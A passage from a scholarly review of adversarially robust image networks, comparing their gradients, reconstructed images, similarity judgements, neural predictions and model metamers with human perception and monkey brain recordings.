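### Gradients that follow the object

To see what the features that survive adversarial training are like, Tsipras and colleagues computed the gradient of the loss with respect to each pixel and displayed it as a picture, after only scaling and clipping. The picture looks like noise for a standard network, but for a robust network it follows edges and other visible parts of the object.

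They also attacked the networks with much larger changes than those used in training. On nine broad categories of ImageNet animals, they trained with a limit of 0.005 per pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1, and attacked with a limit of 0.25. The attacked images still looked like noisy versions of the originals when the target was a standard network, but often looked like animals of another category when the target was a robust network. Blending one of these images with its original produced a fairly smooth transition between the two animals.

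These experiments, which Tsipras and colleagues called "only exploratory", had no human participants, and the researchers themselves judged whether a gradient looked meaningful. But the difference is large, and later experiments used the same idea in more demanding ways.

### Rebuilding an image from a network's activations

*Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations* (Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues, 2019) examines how much of an image's visible content can be recovered from the activations in a network's next-to-last layer, which the network uses to compute its category scores. In the ResNet-50 networks used in the paper, this layer has 2,048 activations, compared with 150,528 numbers in the image.

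The procedure, called inversion, uses gradient descent to change the pixels of an unrelated source image until the network's activations for it match those for a target image. Ilyas and colleagues used the same procedure to filter out non-robust features, while Engstrom and colleagues used it to see what the finished image looks like. Engstrom and colleagues ran 10,000 steps, with practically no limit on how much the image could change.

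With a standard network, the result usually still looked like the source, so a picture of one animal could have nearly the same activations as a picture of a quite different one. With a robust network, the result looked like the target whichever photograph the procedure started from, sharing its main visible features without being an exact copy. The procedure also worked from random noise, and for targets that the network had never trained on, including objects from other ImageNet categories and structured random patterns.

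Engstrom and colleagues limited how far the image could move from the source, to test whether robust networks only seem better here because they react less to small changes, which forces gradient descent to move further. With a standard network, they could closely match the target's activations while staying near the source. A close match with a robust network was possible only when the limit was much larger than the budget used in training. Even under limits too tight for a good match, some recognisable features of the target appeared.

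Researchers also examined single activations by starting from a photograph or from noise and changing the pixels to make one activation as large as possible. In a standard network, the results were mostly unintelligible. In a robust network, a given activation produced the same recognisable pattern from different starting points, and the pattern also appeared in the test photographs that activated it most. By stopping the process early, they could edit part of a photograph, for example by adding stripes or red limbs to an animal, and leave the rest intact.

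Other researchers had obtained clearer pictures from standard networks by adding constraints that favour natural-looking images. Engstrom and colleagues object that these constraints make it hard to tell which parts of a picture come from the network. Their own method doesn't use them, so it compares the two kinds of network fairly. However, the robust networks were much less accurate. On the full ImageNet test, the robust ResNet-50 scored 57.9% and the standard one 76.1%, so the clearer pictures lacked some of what the standard network had learned about the categories.

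### Small perturbations that change what people report

If robust networks use features that matter to people, perturbations that mislead these networks should mislead people too. *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo, 2023) tested this with 119 participants recruited online. Participants saw each picture for 200 milliseconds, then chose among nine categories, including dog, frog, bird and crab.

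They mainly limited the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation to at most 30, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. Two ImageNet photographs are typically about 130 apart, and the largest possible distance is about 388. People can still recognise a picture after random noise of length 30 is added, but the changes are visible. A perturbation of length 30 spread evenly over the image moves each pixel value by about 20 steps out of 255, more than the largest limit in the paired-choice experiments of Veerabadran and colleagues.

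Gaziv and colleagues designed perturbations without human data, using a standard ResNet-50 and three robust ones they had trained with budgets of 1, 3 and 10. Some perturbations only had to move the network away from the correct category, while others had to move it towards a particular wrong one.

With the network trained at a budget of 3, perturbations of length 30 made people report something other than the original category about 90% of the time. When the perturbation aimed at a particular category, people chose that category about 60% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. Perturbations of the same size from the standard network had almost no effect, and neither did blending in part of a real photograph of the target category. (The researchers corrected these rates for inattentive answers.)

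Varying the viewing time between 100 and 800 milliseconds made little difference, so the effect doesn't depend on people having too little time to look properly. The steering also worked on photographs from outside the dataset, succeeding 51% of the time with new photographs of the same categories and 55% with arbitrary pictures from the internet. When the target combined two categories, the perturbed pictures often contained recognisable features of both.

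These effects are far larger than the few percentage points in the earlier experiments with people, and they probably have a different cause. People who report a bird after one of these perturbations usually do so because something in the picture now looks like a bird. The experiment is therefore evidence that a change which moves a robust network strongly from "dog" to "bird" tends to do the same to people, but not that people respond to the faint patterns that mislead standard networks.

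People are still less sensitive to perturbations than robust networks are. To compare them fairly, Gaziv and colleagues tested the perturbations on a second robust network, trained the same way from different starting weights. Perturbations had to be about twice as large to disrupt people's answers as much as the second network's. Some perturbations are therefore large enough to change the network's answer but too small to change most people's.

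### Attacks that change the category for people too

If attacks on robust networks change what people see in an image, some of the networks' failures are not really mistakes. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, measured how often this happens. They trained a CIFAR-10 network on 500 million images, most of them synthetic. It correctly classified 93.68% of ordinary test images, and 73.71% under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, which could change each pixel value by at most 8/255.

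That left 2,629 of the 10,000 test images on which the network failed under attack. Three members of the research team and GPT-4 classified the attacked versions. The people were right about 64% of the time on average, and GPT-4 was right 44% of the time. The researchers counted 727 images as invalid because fewer than two of the four classified them correctly and no person did so with high confidence. In 39% of these, most of the people gave the same wrong answer as the network, and many of the pictures clearly seem to show the wrong animal. The rest of the invalid images were too unclear to recognise.

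The invalid images are not adversarial examples under the definition used so far, because people no longer see the original category in them. Excluding them raises the network's accuracy under attack from 73.71% to 79.49%, so most of its failures are still failures by human standards.

Bartoldson and colleagues estimated human accuracy on the full set at about 90%, assuming that people would correctly classify every image the network got right. The sample was small and unusual, with three participants from the research team, and the attacks targeted the network rather than people. An attack designed for human vision might reduce human accuracy further.

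They also studied whether larger networks and more data would close the gap. For N weights and D flawless synthetic images, the loss under attack followed approximately

L = 6.69/N^0.24 + 9.89/D^0.23 + 0.48

Because the exponents are small, halving the first term takes about 18 times as many weights, and halving the second takes about 20 times as many images. The constant 0.48 remains however large N and D become, and it corresponds to accuracy of about 90%. Bartoldson and colleagues estimated that reaching the human level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading chips of the time.

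The predicted ceiling is close to the paper's estimate of human accuracy, which would make sense if the remaining errors were mostly invalid images. But the match may be a coincidence, because the prediction extrapolates the formula to hundreds of millions of times the computation used for the paper's best network.

Progress on these benchmarks has been slow since then. In April 2026, Bartoldson and colleagues' network was still first for CIFAR-10 on RobustBench, a public leaderboard for robust networks, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) listed it first in June. A rival, MeanSparse, scores 75.28% under AutoAttack but only 73.10% under a stronger attack. For CIFAR-100, the best robust accuracy on RobustBench is 42.66%. For ImageNet, Bunzel gives 62.12% as the top result, with perturbations limited to only 4/255. This figure also belongs to a MeanSparse network, so it too could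 be lower under a stronger attack. The newest networks on the leaderboard date from 2024, so the slow progress may reflect less effort by researchers as well as the difficulty of the problem.

### Stability near the training images

The min-max loss requires the network to give the right answer for every image within the budget, a region called a ball around the training image. The loss doesn't refer to edges, stripes or human vision, but Tsipras and colleagues expect it to bring robust networks closer to human vision, since people also ignore changes within the ball.

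But a network can share people's insensitivity to small perturbations and still differ from them in many other invariances. A green background helps predict the category "frog" and survives a small perturbation, so adversarial training does nothing to discourage a network from using it. Similarly, the threshold in the linear classifier removes weakly predictive inputs and keeps strongly predictive ones, whatever they are. On this competing reading, adversarial training makes the network stable close to the training images, and human-looking features are partly a by-product.

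Some very simple classifiers support this reading. Tsipras and colleagues mention an earlier observation that when a digit classifier compares images with stored templates, attacks on it look like the target digit even without adversarial training. In the Gaussian model of Ilyas and colleagues, adversarial training only moves the classifier closer to plain pixel distance, but an attacker who follows the classifier's gradient still makes the image more like the average member of the other category. A perturbation can therefore look meaningful even if the classifier has little in common with human vision.

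The comparison with standard networks may also exaggerate how much adversarial training adds. Gradient descent finds the change that has the most effect for its size. In a standard network this is usually a change to fragile features, which can hide the network's use of visible features. The permuted relabelling experiment showed that ordinary training can teach a network to recognise the visible animal when the images contain no strong alternative. Standard networks may therefore also have some of the features that inversion reveals in robust ones, but gradient descent can change the output without altering them.

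The main evidence that the human-looking features are more than a minor side effect is that they extend well beyond the objects and perturbation sizes used in training. Engstrom and colleagues rebuilt images of objects that the network had never trained on, and Gaziv and colleagues changed people's answers with perturbations ten times as large as those in training. Stability in separate small regions would not by itself be a reason to expect these results. But the same weights have to keep the network's answers stable around more than a million photographs, and the features that survive this requirement also determine its output elsewhere, so they may be widespread even if they are a by-product.

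Stronger adversarial training does not keep bringing networks closer to people, which fits the idea that similarity to people is a partial by-product of this training. In the steering experiment, Gaziv and colleagues measured the perturbation length needed for people to choose the target more than 10% of the time. It was about 9 for the network trained with a budget of 3 and about 11 for the one trained with a budget of 10. Perturbations from the network trained with a budget of 1 did not reach this level within the experiment's main perturbation budget of 30.

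People can also sometimes see changes within the ball of allowed perturbations, though adversarial training assumes they can't. Bartoldson and colleagues show a CIFAR-10 picture of a horse that could pass for either a horse or a dog after the kind of attack used in training. The picture keeps the label "horse" during adversarial training, which trains the network to ignore a difference that people can see.

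## Similarity judgements and brain recordings compared with robust networks

A robust network whose perturbations make people see a bird could still differ from people in which ordinary pictures it treats as similar. For example, it might treat birds as more like aeroplanes than like squirrels. To find out whether adversarial training makes a network's similarity structure more like the human one, researchers have to measure both.

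### Measuring which images count as alike

In the simplest task, a person sees a reference image and two others, and chooses which of the two is more like the reference. Researchers work out a network's choice from its activations. If φ(x) is the list of activations for an image x, they usually define the similarity of two images as the cosine of the angle between their lists:

sim(x₁, x₂) = φ(x₁)·φ(x₂) / ( ‖φ(x₁)‖ ‖φ(x₂)‖ )

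The network's choice is the image with the higher similarity to the reference. Its score is the percentage of choices that match people's, and guessing would score 50%.

In the odd-one-out task, a person sees three images and picks the one least like the other two. For a network, researchers find the most similar pair and count the remaining image as the odd one. Guessing scores 33%. The three images can show unrelated things, such as a dog, a canoe and a cart, so the task can reveal how a person or network arranges whole categories.

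Researchers can also compare a network with recordings of brain activity, usually by building an encoding model. They fit a weighted sum of the network's activations to a neuron's responses to some images, then use it to predict the neuron's responses to new images. Because the weights are fitted to the neuron's responses, the model can predict well even if many of the network's features have no counterpart in the brain.

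### Choosing the closer image

Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, used the first task to test versions of CLIP. CLIP combines an image network with a text network, and its training on captioned pictures teaches the two to produce similar activations for a picture and its caption. Croce and colleagues trained the image network further on perturbed ImageNet pictures, with a limit of 4/255 per pixel value. One of their methods needs no labels. For each picture x, it lowers

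max over δ of ‖φ₀(x) − φ(x + δ)‖²

where φ₀ is the original network and φ is the new one. The new network learns to respond to every slightly perturbed picture as the original network responded to the clean one.

The comparison used two collections of human choices. BAPPS contains 64-by-64-pixel patches of photographs that people compared with distorted versions. NIGHTS contains larger synthetic images that vary in properties such as pose, perspective, colour, shape and the number of items. The table gives the percentage of choices that matched people's for networks made robust by the label-free method. DINO is a network that learned from pictures without labels or captions.

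| Network | NIGHTS, original | NIGHTS, robust | BAPPS, original | BAPPS, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, ViT-B/32 | 85.1% | 91.1% | 69.1% | 74.1% |
| CLIP, ViT-B/16 | 85.1% | 90.6% | 68.3% | 74.1% |
| CLIP, ViT-L/14 | 81.7% | 87.2% | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| CLIP, ConvNeXt-B | 87.2% | 90.6% | 68.2% | 74.0% |
| DINO, ViT-B/16 | 90.2% | 90.9% | 71.5% | 74.4% |

Every network improved, although the robust CLIP networks lost accuracy at ordinary classification. People don't always agree with one another on BAPPS, and *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues, 2026) gives 83% as the practical ceiling. Adversarial training closed about a third of the gap to that ceiling for the first network in the table.

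Croce and colleagues suggest that adversarial training suppresses non-robust features and so gives features connected with meaning more influence. Their next experiment supports the idea that the original networks already had most of the features needed to match human judgements. After a little training on the human choices in NIGHTS, the first network in the table reached 94.8% on new NIGHTS images and its robust version reached 95.3%. For ConvNeXt-B, the original reached 95.4% and the robust version 95.3%. On BAPPS, the robust versions kept an advantage of about three percentage points.

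BAPPS and NIGHTS mostly test fine distinctions. BAPPS compares a patch with damaged copies of itself, and the label-free method similarly trains a network to treat a picture and slightly altered copies of it as alike. The gains on NIGHTS are harder to explain by this similarity, because a change of pose alters a picture by far more than a few steps in each pixel value. Neither collection tests broader comparisons, such as whether a network treats pandas as more like gibbons than like trucks.

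Networks can also become more like people without adversarial training. Chang Ortega and colleagues varied the balance between two training goals, predicting an image's label and modelling which images are likely to occur. Agreement with people was highest at an intermediate balance on all six of their benchmarks, including BAPPS.

### Agreement with monkeys, image by image

Two observers can be equally accurate but uncertain about different images. For example, if both sort cats from dogs with 90% accuracy, one may be uncertain about fluffy cats and the other about cats seen from behind. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (Qian, Geisler and Wei, 2025) measured how far networks and monkeys are uncertain about the same images.

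They used existing recordings from two macaques that had looked at 3,200 images of objects in eight categories, including animals, boats, cars and faces. For each monkey, they had the responses of 100 neurons in V4 and the inferior temporal cortex (IT), two late stages of the brain's object-recognition pathway. IT comes after V4.

For each pair of categories, such as boats and cars, Qian and colleagues found the direction in an observer's activity that best separates the two. An image's position along this direction is its decision variable, which is high for an obvious boat, low for an obvious car and intermediate for a doubtful case. They correlated two observers' decision variables over the images within each category and averaged the results over all pairs. Working within a category matters because any two competent observers will agree that boats generally differ from cars.

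Noise in the recordings would lower these correlations even if two observers worked identically. To correct for this, Qian and colleagues split each observer's neurons or network units into two halves and computed

corrected correlation = r_cross / r_self

where r_cross is the average correlation between halves of different observers and r_self is the average correlation between halves of the same observer. (Both are geometric means.) Suppose the two halves of a network correlate at 0.8, the two halves of a monkey's neurons at 0.5, and the network's halves with the monkey's at 0.18. Then r_self is √(0.8 × 0.5), or 0.63, and the corrected correlation is 0.28.

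| Observers compared | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| The two monkeys | 0.57 |
| 43 standard ImageNet networks and the monkeys | 0.29 |
| 13 networks trained on larger datasets and the monkeys | 0.24 |
| 9 robust ImageNet networks and the monkeys | 0.27 |
| Robust networks and one another | 0.69 |

Adversarial training did not bring the networks' arrangement of images within a category closer to the monkeys'. The robust networks agreed with one another more than the two monkeys did, and their agreement with standard networks dropped sharply. Adversarial training therefore changes this arrangement in much the same way across different networks.

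The robust networks' lower accuracy is unlikely to explain their results. Among the standard networks, the more accurate ones were less like the monkeys (a correlation of −0.70), so lower accuracy should, if anything, have made the robust networks more like the monkeys. The Gaussian model of Ilyas and colleagues suggests one reason why robust networks converge. In that model, adversarial training blends each classifier's way of measuring distance with the attacker's, and these networks all faced attackers that measured distance in pixel values. Their similar training procedures probably also contributed.

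The size of the gap between networks and brains depends on the measure. Earlier studies counted how often two observers make the same mistakes, and found very low agreement between people and networks but very high agreement among networks. Qian and colleagues show that this measure falls when two observers differ in accuracy and rises when they share a bias towards certain answers. When they applied this measure to the monkey data with a less biased way of reading out answers, networks agreed with one another about as much as the monkeys did (0.23 and 0.22), and somewhat less with the monkeys (0.13).

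Recordings from 200 neurons in two monkeys are limited evidence about primate vision. Qian and colleagues also warn that the objects may matter less to monkeys than to people. Even so, the recordings showed no large benefit from adversarial training, and a benefit of that size should have been visible.

### Predicting neurons and controlling them

Other experiments with brain recordings, which use specially made images, favour robust networks. Hundreds of networks now predict the responses of high-level visual cortex to natural images almost equally well. *Parametric control along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences* (Prince, Wang and colleagues, 2025) therefore tested whether encoding models could also be used to control neurons.

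Researchers recorded from face-selective parts of the inferior temporal (IT) cortex in two macaques and built encoding models from a standard ResNet-50 and a robust one. The two models predicted responses to new natural images about equally well. For each of five recording sites, the researchers used each model's gradients to make 11 versions of each of ten photographs, designed to raise or lower the site's activity in even steps. The next day they showed these images to the monkey with that recording site.

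The predicted and measured responses had an average correlation of 0.855 in the first monkey and 0.711 in the second with the robust network, compared with 0.470 and 0.308 with the standard network. The standard network's images had some of the intended effect, but much less than the robust network's. The robust network's images emphasised the contours of faces, while the standard network's emphasised local texture such as hair and fur. The researchers also made images for which one network predicted strong firing and the other predicted weak firing, and only the robust network's predictions correlated positively with the measured responses.

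This careful comparison covers one pair of networks at a few sites that respond to faces, but related work has found similar results. An abstract in *SfN 2025 Nanosymposium* (2025) reports that robust versions of both a ResNet and a vision transformer consistently changed neurons' responses as intended. *A Regression Theory of Dissociation between Brain Prediction and Control* describes a wider evaluation by Prince, Wang and others, in which models that failed to control neurons tended to change only the fine detail of an image. Some of these models could still predict which images made with other models would work, so they must have contained features that matter to the neurons, even though their own gradients led mainly to other features.

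The same pattern appears in hearing. Skrill, Feather and Norman-Haignere (2025), in *Universally Controversial Stimuli Reveal that Adversarial Robustness Improves DNN Prediction Accuracy*, compared a standard and a robust network that recognise spoken words. They used fMRI, which tracks blood flow in small blocks of brain tissue. On natural sounds, the two networks' predictions for the auditory cortex were too alike to distinguish with any recording. They therefore synthesised sounds for which the predictions were uncorrelated, and played them to six new listeners. The robust network still predicted the brain responses accurately, while the standard network's accuracy fell to near zero.

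These synthetic sounds were a harder test for the standard network than for the robust one, because a search for sounds on which the two models disagree can easily exploit the standard network's fragile features, to which the brain may not respond at all. The standard network predicted brain responses to such sounds badly, but it did just as well as the robust network on natural sounds. Both groups published further papers in August 2026, which *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) cites. Skrill and colleagues again concluded that robustness substantially improves predictions across the auditory cortex.

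McNeal and Ratan Murty (2025), in *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes in robustified, but not standard, models*, used existing fMRI data from four people to build encoding models of brain areas that respond to faces, bodies and scenes. They then looked at the directions in which a small change to an image most affects each model. Changes too small for people to notice drastically altered the predictions of most standard models, and a change designed for one standard model had little effect on another. Robust models were more stable, and changes designed for them transferred better.

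When McNeal and Ratan Murty allowed larger changes, the robust models' images also made sense. Images designed for the face area became more or less face-like, and some designed for the scene area turned people into parts of the background. But all the brain responses to these images are predictions, because the researchers did not scan anyone viewing them. The study shows that robust models agree better with one another and with what each area is known for. It does not show whether real brains respond to the same changes, which experiments like Prince and colleagues' can test.

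Guy Gaziv and James DiCarlo, who had earlier used robust networks to change what people report seeing, have since tried to control groups of neurons in IT. In *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations* (2025), Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues recorded from about ten sites at a time in three macaques. They fitted a robust ResNet-50 to the responses and, overnight, designed image perturbations to raise activity at chosen sites without changing it at the others. The next day, activity typically moved 2.7 standard deviations in the intended direction, compared with a normal range of about four for a site. This shift was about 2.6 times the size of the side effects.

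The network predicted larger effects than the monkeys showed, so it is an imperfect model of IT. The main experiments used only a robust network, so evidence for its advantage over standard ones has to come from elsewhere. Surprisingly, perturbations that looked nearly imperceptible to the researchers pushed the neurons into states that natural images rarely produce. Gaziv and colleagues suggest that many different states of IT may correspond to much the same perception. If so, two images that look the same to people can produce quite different activity in IT, and a network's similarity to IT is an uncertain guide to similarity in human perception.

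### Straight paths through a video

A video gives another way to compare similarity structures, because its frames trace a path through a network's activations. Harrington, DuTell and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring perceptual straightness in learned visual representations*, measured how much this path bends. If xₜ is the list of activations for frame t, the change from the previous frame is vₜ = xₜ − xₜ₋₁, and the curvature at t is the angle between one change and the next:

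cₜ = arccos( vₜ·vₜ₊₁ / (‖vₜ‖ ‖vₜ₊₁‖) )

Suppose a bright dot crosses a row of three pixels. The frames are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The changes between them are (−1, 1, 0) and (0, −1, 1), and the angle between these changes is 120°. A representation that records only the dot's position goes from 1 to 2 to 3, so its curvature is zero. Earlier experiments had found that natural videos follow straighter paths in human perception than in pixel values.

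Among networks that recognise objects, every robust network had a straighter path than its standard counterpart, and most had a straighter path than the pixels. The standard networks' paths were generally more curved than the pixels' path. Training for other kinds of robustness, such as resistance to blur and other image damage, did not straighten the path.

The effect also depended on the task. Harrington and colleagues tested segmentation networks, which assign a category to every pixel. Adversarial training straightened their paths only slightly, and in every network the path was still more curved than the path of the pixels themselves. The researchers expected this because a moving object keeps its category but covers different pixels. Straightness therefore seems to come from combining adversarial training with a task whose correct answer stays the same as objects move.

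The networks in this comparison date from 2022 or earlier. Straightness is also a weak test of whether two perceivers find the same things similar. A network that responded only to overall brightness would give a perfectly straight path for a video of a sunrise but have almost nothing else in common with human vision.

### Small changes and the overall arrangement

The results that favour robust networks mostly concern small differences between images, such as slight distortions, gradual changes to a photograph and successive frames of a video. Qian and colleagues compared responses to separate photographs and found no advantage for robust networks, which is compatible with those results.

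Suppose a network represents each image by two numbers, P and S. P depends on visible content and has a standard deviation of 10 across ordinary photographs. S depends on a faint pixel pattern, is unrelated to P and has a standard deviation of 1. A perturbation within the budget can change P by at most 0.1 and S by at most 5. If adversarial training removes S, the largest change an attacker can cause falls by a factor of about 50. But the total variance across photographs falls only from 101 to 100, so the distances between photographs hardly change. If animals with similar backgrounds have similar values of P, but people group animals by shape, removing S does not correct the mismatch.

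The example also shows why two encoding models can predict a neuron equally well but differ greatly in how well they can be used to control it. Across ordinary photographs, P + S has a correlation of 0.995 with P alone, so both predict a neuron that follows P about equally well. But following the gradient of P + S changes almost only S, which doesn't affect the neuron.

Adversarial training of real networks does more than remove a small component; it evidently changes the overall arrangement of images. In Qian and colleagues' test, it greatly reduced the agreement between robust and standard networks. *Small-scale adversarial perturbations expose differences between predictive encoding models* found that it also made encoding models somewhat worse at predicting human brain responses. However, nothing in the training loss favours a human arrangement of images that are far apart.

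The studies may also disagree partly because Croce and colleagues mainly compared CLIP networks with people, while Qian and colleagues compared ImageNet networks with monkeys. A more decisive experiment would give the same pairs of standard and robust networks an odd-one-out task with unrelated objects.

### Training on human judgements

Networks can be trained directly to judge similarity more as people do. In a 2025 paper in *Nature*, Lukas Muttenthaler and colleagues further trained large vision networks to match human similarity judgements. This changes how the networks arrange images in general, including images that are far apart, whose arrangement adversarial training does not control.

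On NIGHTS, adversarial training raised the agreement of CLIP's ViT-B/32 with people from 85.1% to 91.1%, and training on human choices raised it to 94.8%. The comparison is rough, and it favours training on human choices, which used the same kind of task as the test. Such training can also be too narrow. When Croce and colleagues used similarity to sort safe images from sexual ones, training on NIGHTS reduced the share of safe images that their robust ConvNeXt-B recognised from 88.6% to 78.4%.

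Human similarity judgements also depend on what else is in view. *Context sensitivity improves human-machine visual alignment* (Born, Neuhäuser and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a dog, a canoe and a horse-drawn cart. The cart resembles the dog because both pictures contain an animal, and it resembles the canoe because both show a vehicle. When people saw these images with a picture of a deer, their choices made the canoe the odd one out, whereas a model that ignored the deer picked the dog.

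Born and colleagues allowed the context image c to change the weight of each feature:

sim(i, j given c) = xᵢᵀ A_c xⱼ

Here xᵢ and xⱼ are the activations for two images, and A_c is a matrix computed from the context image. In a simple case with one number for animals and one for vehicles, the dog is (1, 0), the canoe is (0, 1) and the cart is (0.71, 0.71). Without a context, the cart is equally similar to both, at 0.71. If using the deer as the context doubles the weight of the animal feature and halves that of the vehicle feature, the cart's similarity to the dog rises to about 1.4 and its similarity to the canoe falls to about 0.35.

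This addition improved the prediction of human choices by up to 15% over a model without context. It helped three large vision networks and the versions that Muttenthaler and colleagues had already trained on human judgements. However, the data may exaggerate the effect. People had originally chosen the two of eight images that were most similar to a central image, and Born and colleagues turned these choices into odd-one-out trials by adding an image that people had not chosen. The central image was therefore the standard of comparison, rather than just background. A person could also have picked one image for its colour and the other for its shape, without finding the two alike.

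Even a smaller effect would complicate the comparison with robust networks, because adversarial training produces one fixed arrangement of images and people seem to use several.

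## Images a network treats as the same and people do not

Similarity tests can miss a large disagreement between networks and people because they include only images that someone thought to compare. A network might rank the similarity of panda, gibbon and truck photographs as people do, yet respond identically to a panda and a patch of static. Researchers look for such cases by finding images that produce the same response in a network and then asking people what they see.

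### Two kinds of mismatch

Adversarial examples reveal oversensitivity, in which a network's response changes although people see the same category. Excess invariance is the opposite mismatch, in which the response stays the same although people see a different category. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, defined both by comparing an image x with an altered version x*. If D is the network's label and o is the label people give, the definitions are

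oversensitivity: D(x*) ≠ D(x), but o(x*) = o(x)

excess invariance: D(x*) = D(x), but o(x*) ≠ o(x)

The same image can show either oversensitivity or excess invariance, depending on which image it is compared with. Suppose people call an image a cat and a network calls it a dog. Comparing it with an almost identical image that the network correctly labels a cat shows oversensitivity. Comparing it with a photograph of a dog that the network also labels correctly shows excess invariance.

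Jacobsen and colleagues tested how far excess invariance can go by building an ImageNet network that also runs backwards, from activations to an image. Its last layer contains 1,000 category scores and many other numbers that play no part in the classification. They combined the scores from one photograph with the other numbers from a second, then ran the network backwards. The resulting image looked much like the second photograph, but the network gave it exactly the same probabilities for all 1,000 categories as the first. The network was about as accurate as VGG19, a common design. Gradient descent also found images of this kind for an ordinary ResNet. The researchers attribute this to the usual training loss, which rewards features that are sufficient to predict the label but does not reward using everything in the image that bears on the category.

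A network needs some invariance to recognise a cup from different angles. To judge similarity as people do, it must ignore the same changes they do.

### From colour vision to networks

People also see some physically different things as the same. Human colour vision relies on three types of sensor, so two lights with different mixtures of wavelengths look the same if they produce the same three responses. Vision scientists call such lights metamers.

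In a simplified example, a light has four wavelength bands with strengths a, b, c and d, and the three sensors respond with a + b, b + c and c + d. Lights with strengths (2, 1, 2, 1) and (1, 2, 1, 2) both produce the responses (3, 3, 3), so nobody could tell them apart. Researchers have since extended the idea to textures, sounds and whole scenes. In *Generating metamers of human scene understanding* (2026), an artificial scene counts as a metamer if someone who saw the original judges the two to be the same.

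A model metamer is an artificial input that produces nearly the same activations in a network as a natural one. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) used metamers to test whether networks and people share their invariances. They started from random noise and changed its pixels for 24,000 steps to match a photograph's activations. This is much like the inversion that Engstrom and colleagues used on robust networks, but Feather, Leclerc and colleagues matched activations at many stages of each network, not only the next-to-last layer, and measured which of the resulting images people could recognise.

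In these networks, each stage computes its activations from the stages before it, so two images that match at one stage also match at every later stage. Invariance can therefore grow from stage to stage but never shrink. Feather and colleagues kept a metamer only if it matched the photograph far better than random pairs of images match each other, and if the network put the metamer and the photograph in the same category.

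About 20 people took part in each experiment. They saw an image for 300 milliseconds, followed by a noise pattern, and chose among 16 categories such as dog, chair and aeroplane. Guessing would be right 6.25% of the time. A metamer only had to look like the right kind of thing, not identical to the photograph, because people notice many differences that don't matter for naming an object. This makes the experiment a lenient test of whether a network ignores what people ignore.

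### Recognition at early and late stages

Metamers from early stages closely resembled the original photographs, and people recognised them easily. Recognition fell from stage to stage and was near chance at the latest stages of all five standard ImageNet networks in the first experiment. Many of these late metamers looked like noise, and people's wrong answers showed no reliable pattern. One of the five networks ranked first at the time on a benchmark for predicting brain responses. Five more networks, trained on larger datasets, gave similar results.

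Training on category labels might teach a network to discard information it doesn't need to predict them, so Feather and colleagues also tested four self-supervised networks, which learn without labels by giving similar activations to different crops of the same picture. People's recognition of metamers from the final stages was again close to chance. The result was similar for two networks that recognise spoken words. People listened to two-second clips and identified the middle word from a list of 793, but metamers from late stages sounded like noise to them.

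Another possible cause was the networks' reliance on texture. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues (2018) combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. A standard ResNet-50 labelled a cat with elephant skin "Indian elephant" with 63.9% confidence, whereas people mostly go by shape in such pictures. They reduced this bias by training the same design on Stylized-ImageNet, whose pictures keep the objects' shapes but have altered textures. Feather and colleagues made metamers from two networks trained on this dataset, and people found them as hard to recognise as those from ordinary networks.

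Researchers now dispute whether networks have a texture bias at all. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) argue that the textures in the earlier pictures still contained pieces of shape and covered the background as well as the object. People in the earlier experiments also answered by clicking on silhouettes, which may have drawn their attention to shape. Burgert and colleagues removed one kind of information at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. A standard ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy when they smoothed away texture, but only 28% when they cut the picture into a six-by-six grid and shuffled the pieces. People kept 76% after the same shuffling.

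These results suggest that the older network relies heavily on local shape (the outlines of an object's parts). A ResNet-50 with more modern training kept 62% of its accuracy after the shuffling, so the weakness is not inherent in the design. Neither account of which features networks rely on explains the metamers, because they were still unrecognisable to people when the network had been trained to rely more on shape.

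### Adversarial training makes metamers clearer

Adversarial training was not guaranteed to make networks respond to large changes that people see. It reduces oversensitivity, but its loss does not penalise a network for failing to respond to those changes.

People recognised the metamers of all five adversarially trained vision networks in the main comparison significantly more often than those of standard networks. Training with random perturbations of the same size did not produce this benefit. To test whether adversarial training merely makes metamers less noisy, Feather and colleagues added a preference for smooth images to the search for a standard network's metamers. This improved recognition, but by less than adversarial training did.

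People still found late-stage metamers harder to recognise than natural photographs, however the network was trained. Having only 16 categories to choose from probably makes the robust networks look better than they are, because people can pick the right category even when a picture is badly distorted.

Adversarial training also helped the speech networks in most cases. The gains were larger when the perturbations changed the network's simulation of the inner ear's output rather than the sound wave itself. The stage at which small changes are made evidently affects which invariances a network learns.

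The benefit may have the same cause as the clearer images that inversion produces with robust networks. Adversarial training makes it harder for the search to reproduce the activations for a dog just by adding faint patterns to noise. An unrecognisable metamer therefore shows that an image can produce those activations without a visible dog, but it doesn't show that the network ignores the dog in ordinary photographs.

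### Equal robustness, different metamers

If this were the whole explanation, more robust networks should have more recognisable metamers. Across 26 vision networks, robustness correlated with the recognisability of final-stage metamers at 0.73, but this came mostly from the gap between networks with and without adversarial training. Feather and colleagues therefore tested 25 adversarially trained networks whose robustness varied considerably. Among these, the correlation was 0.31, which was not statistically significant (P = 0.099).

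With only 25 networks, this result is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about zero to 0.6, so it rules out a very close connection but not a moderate one.

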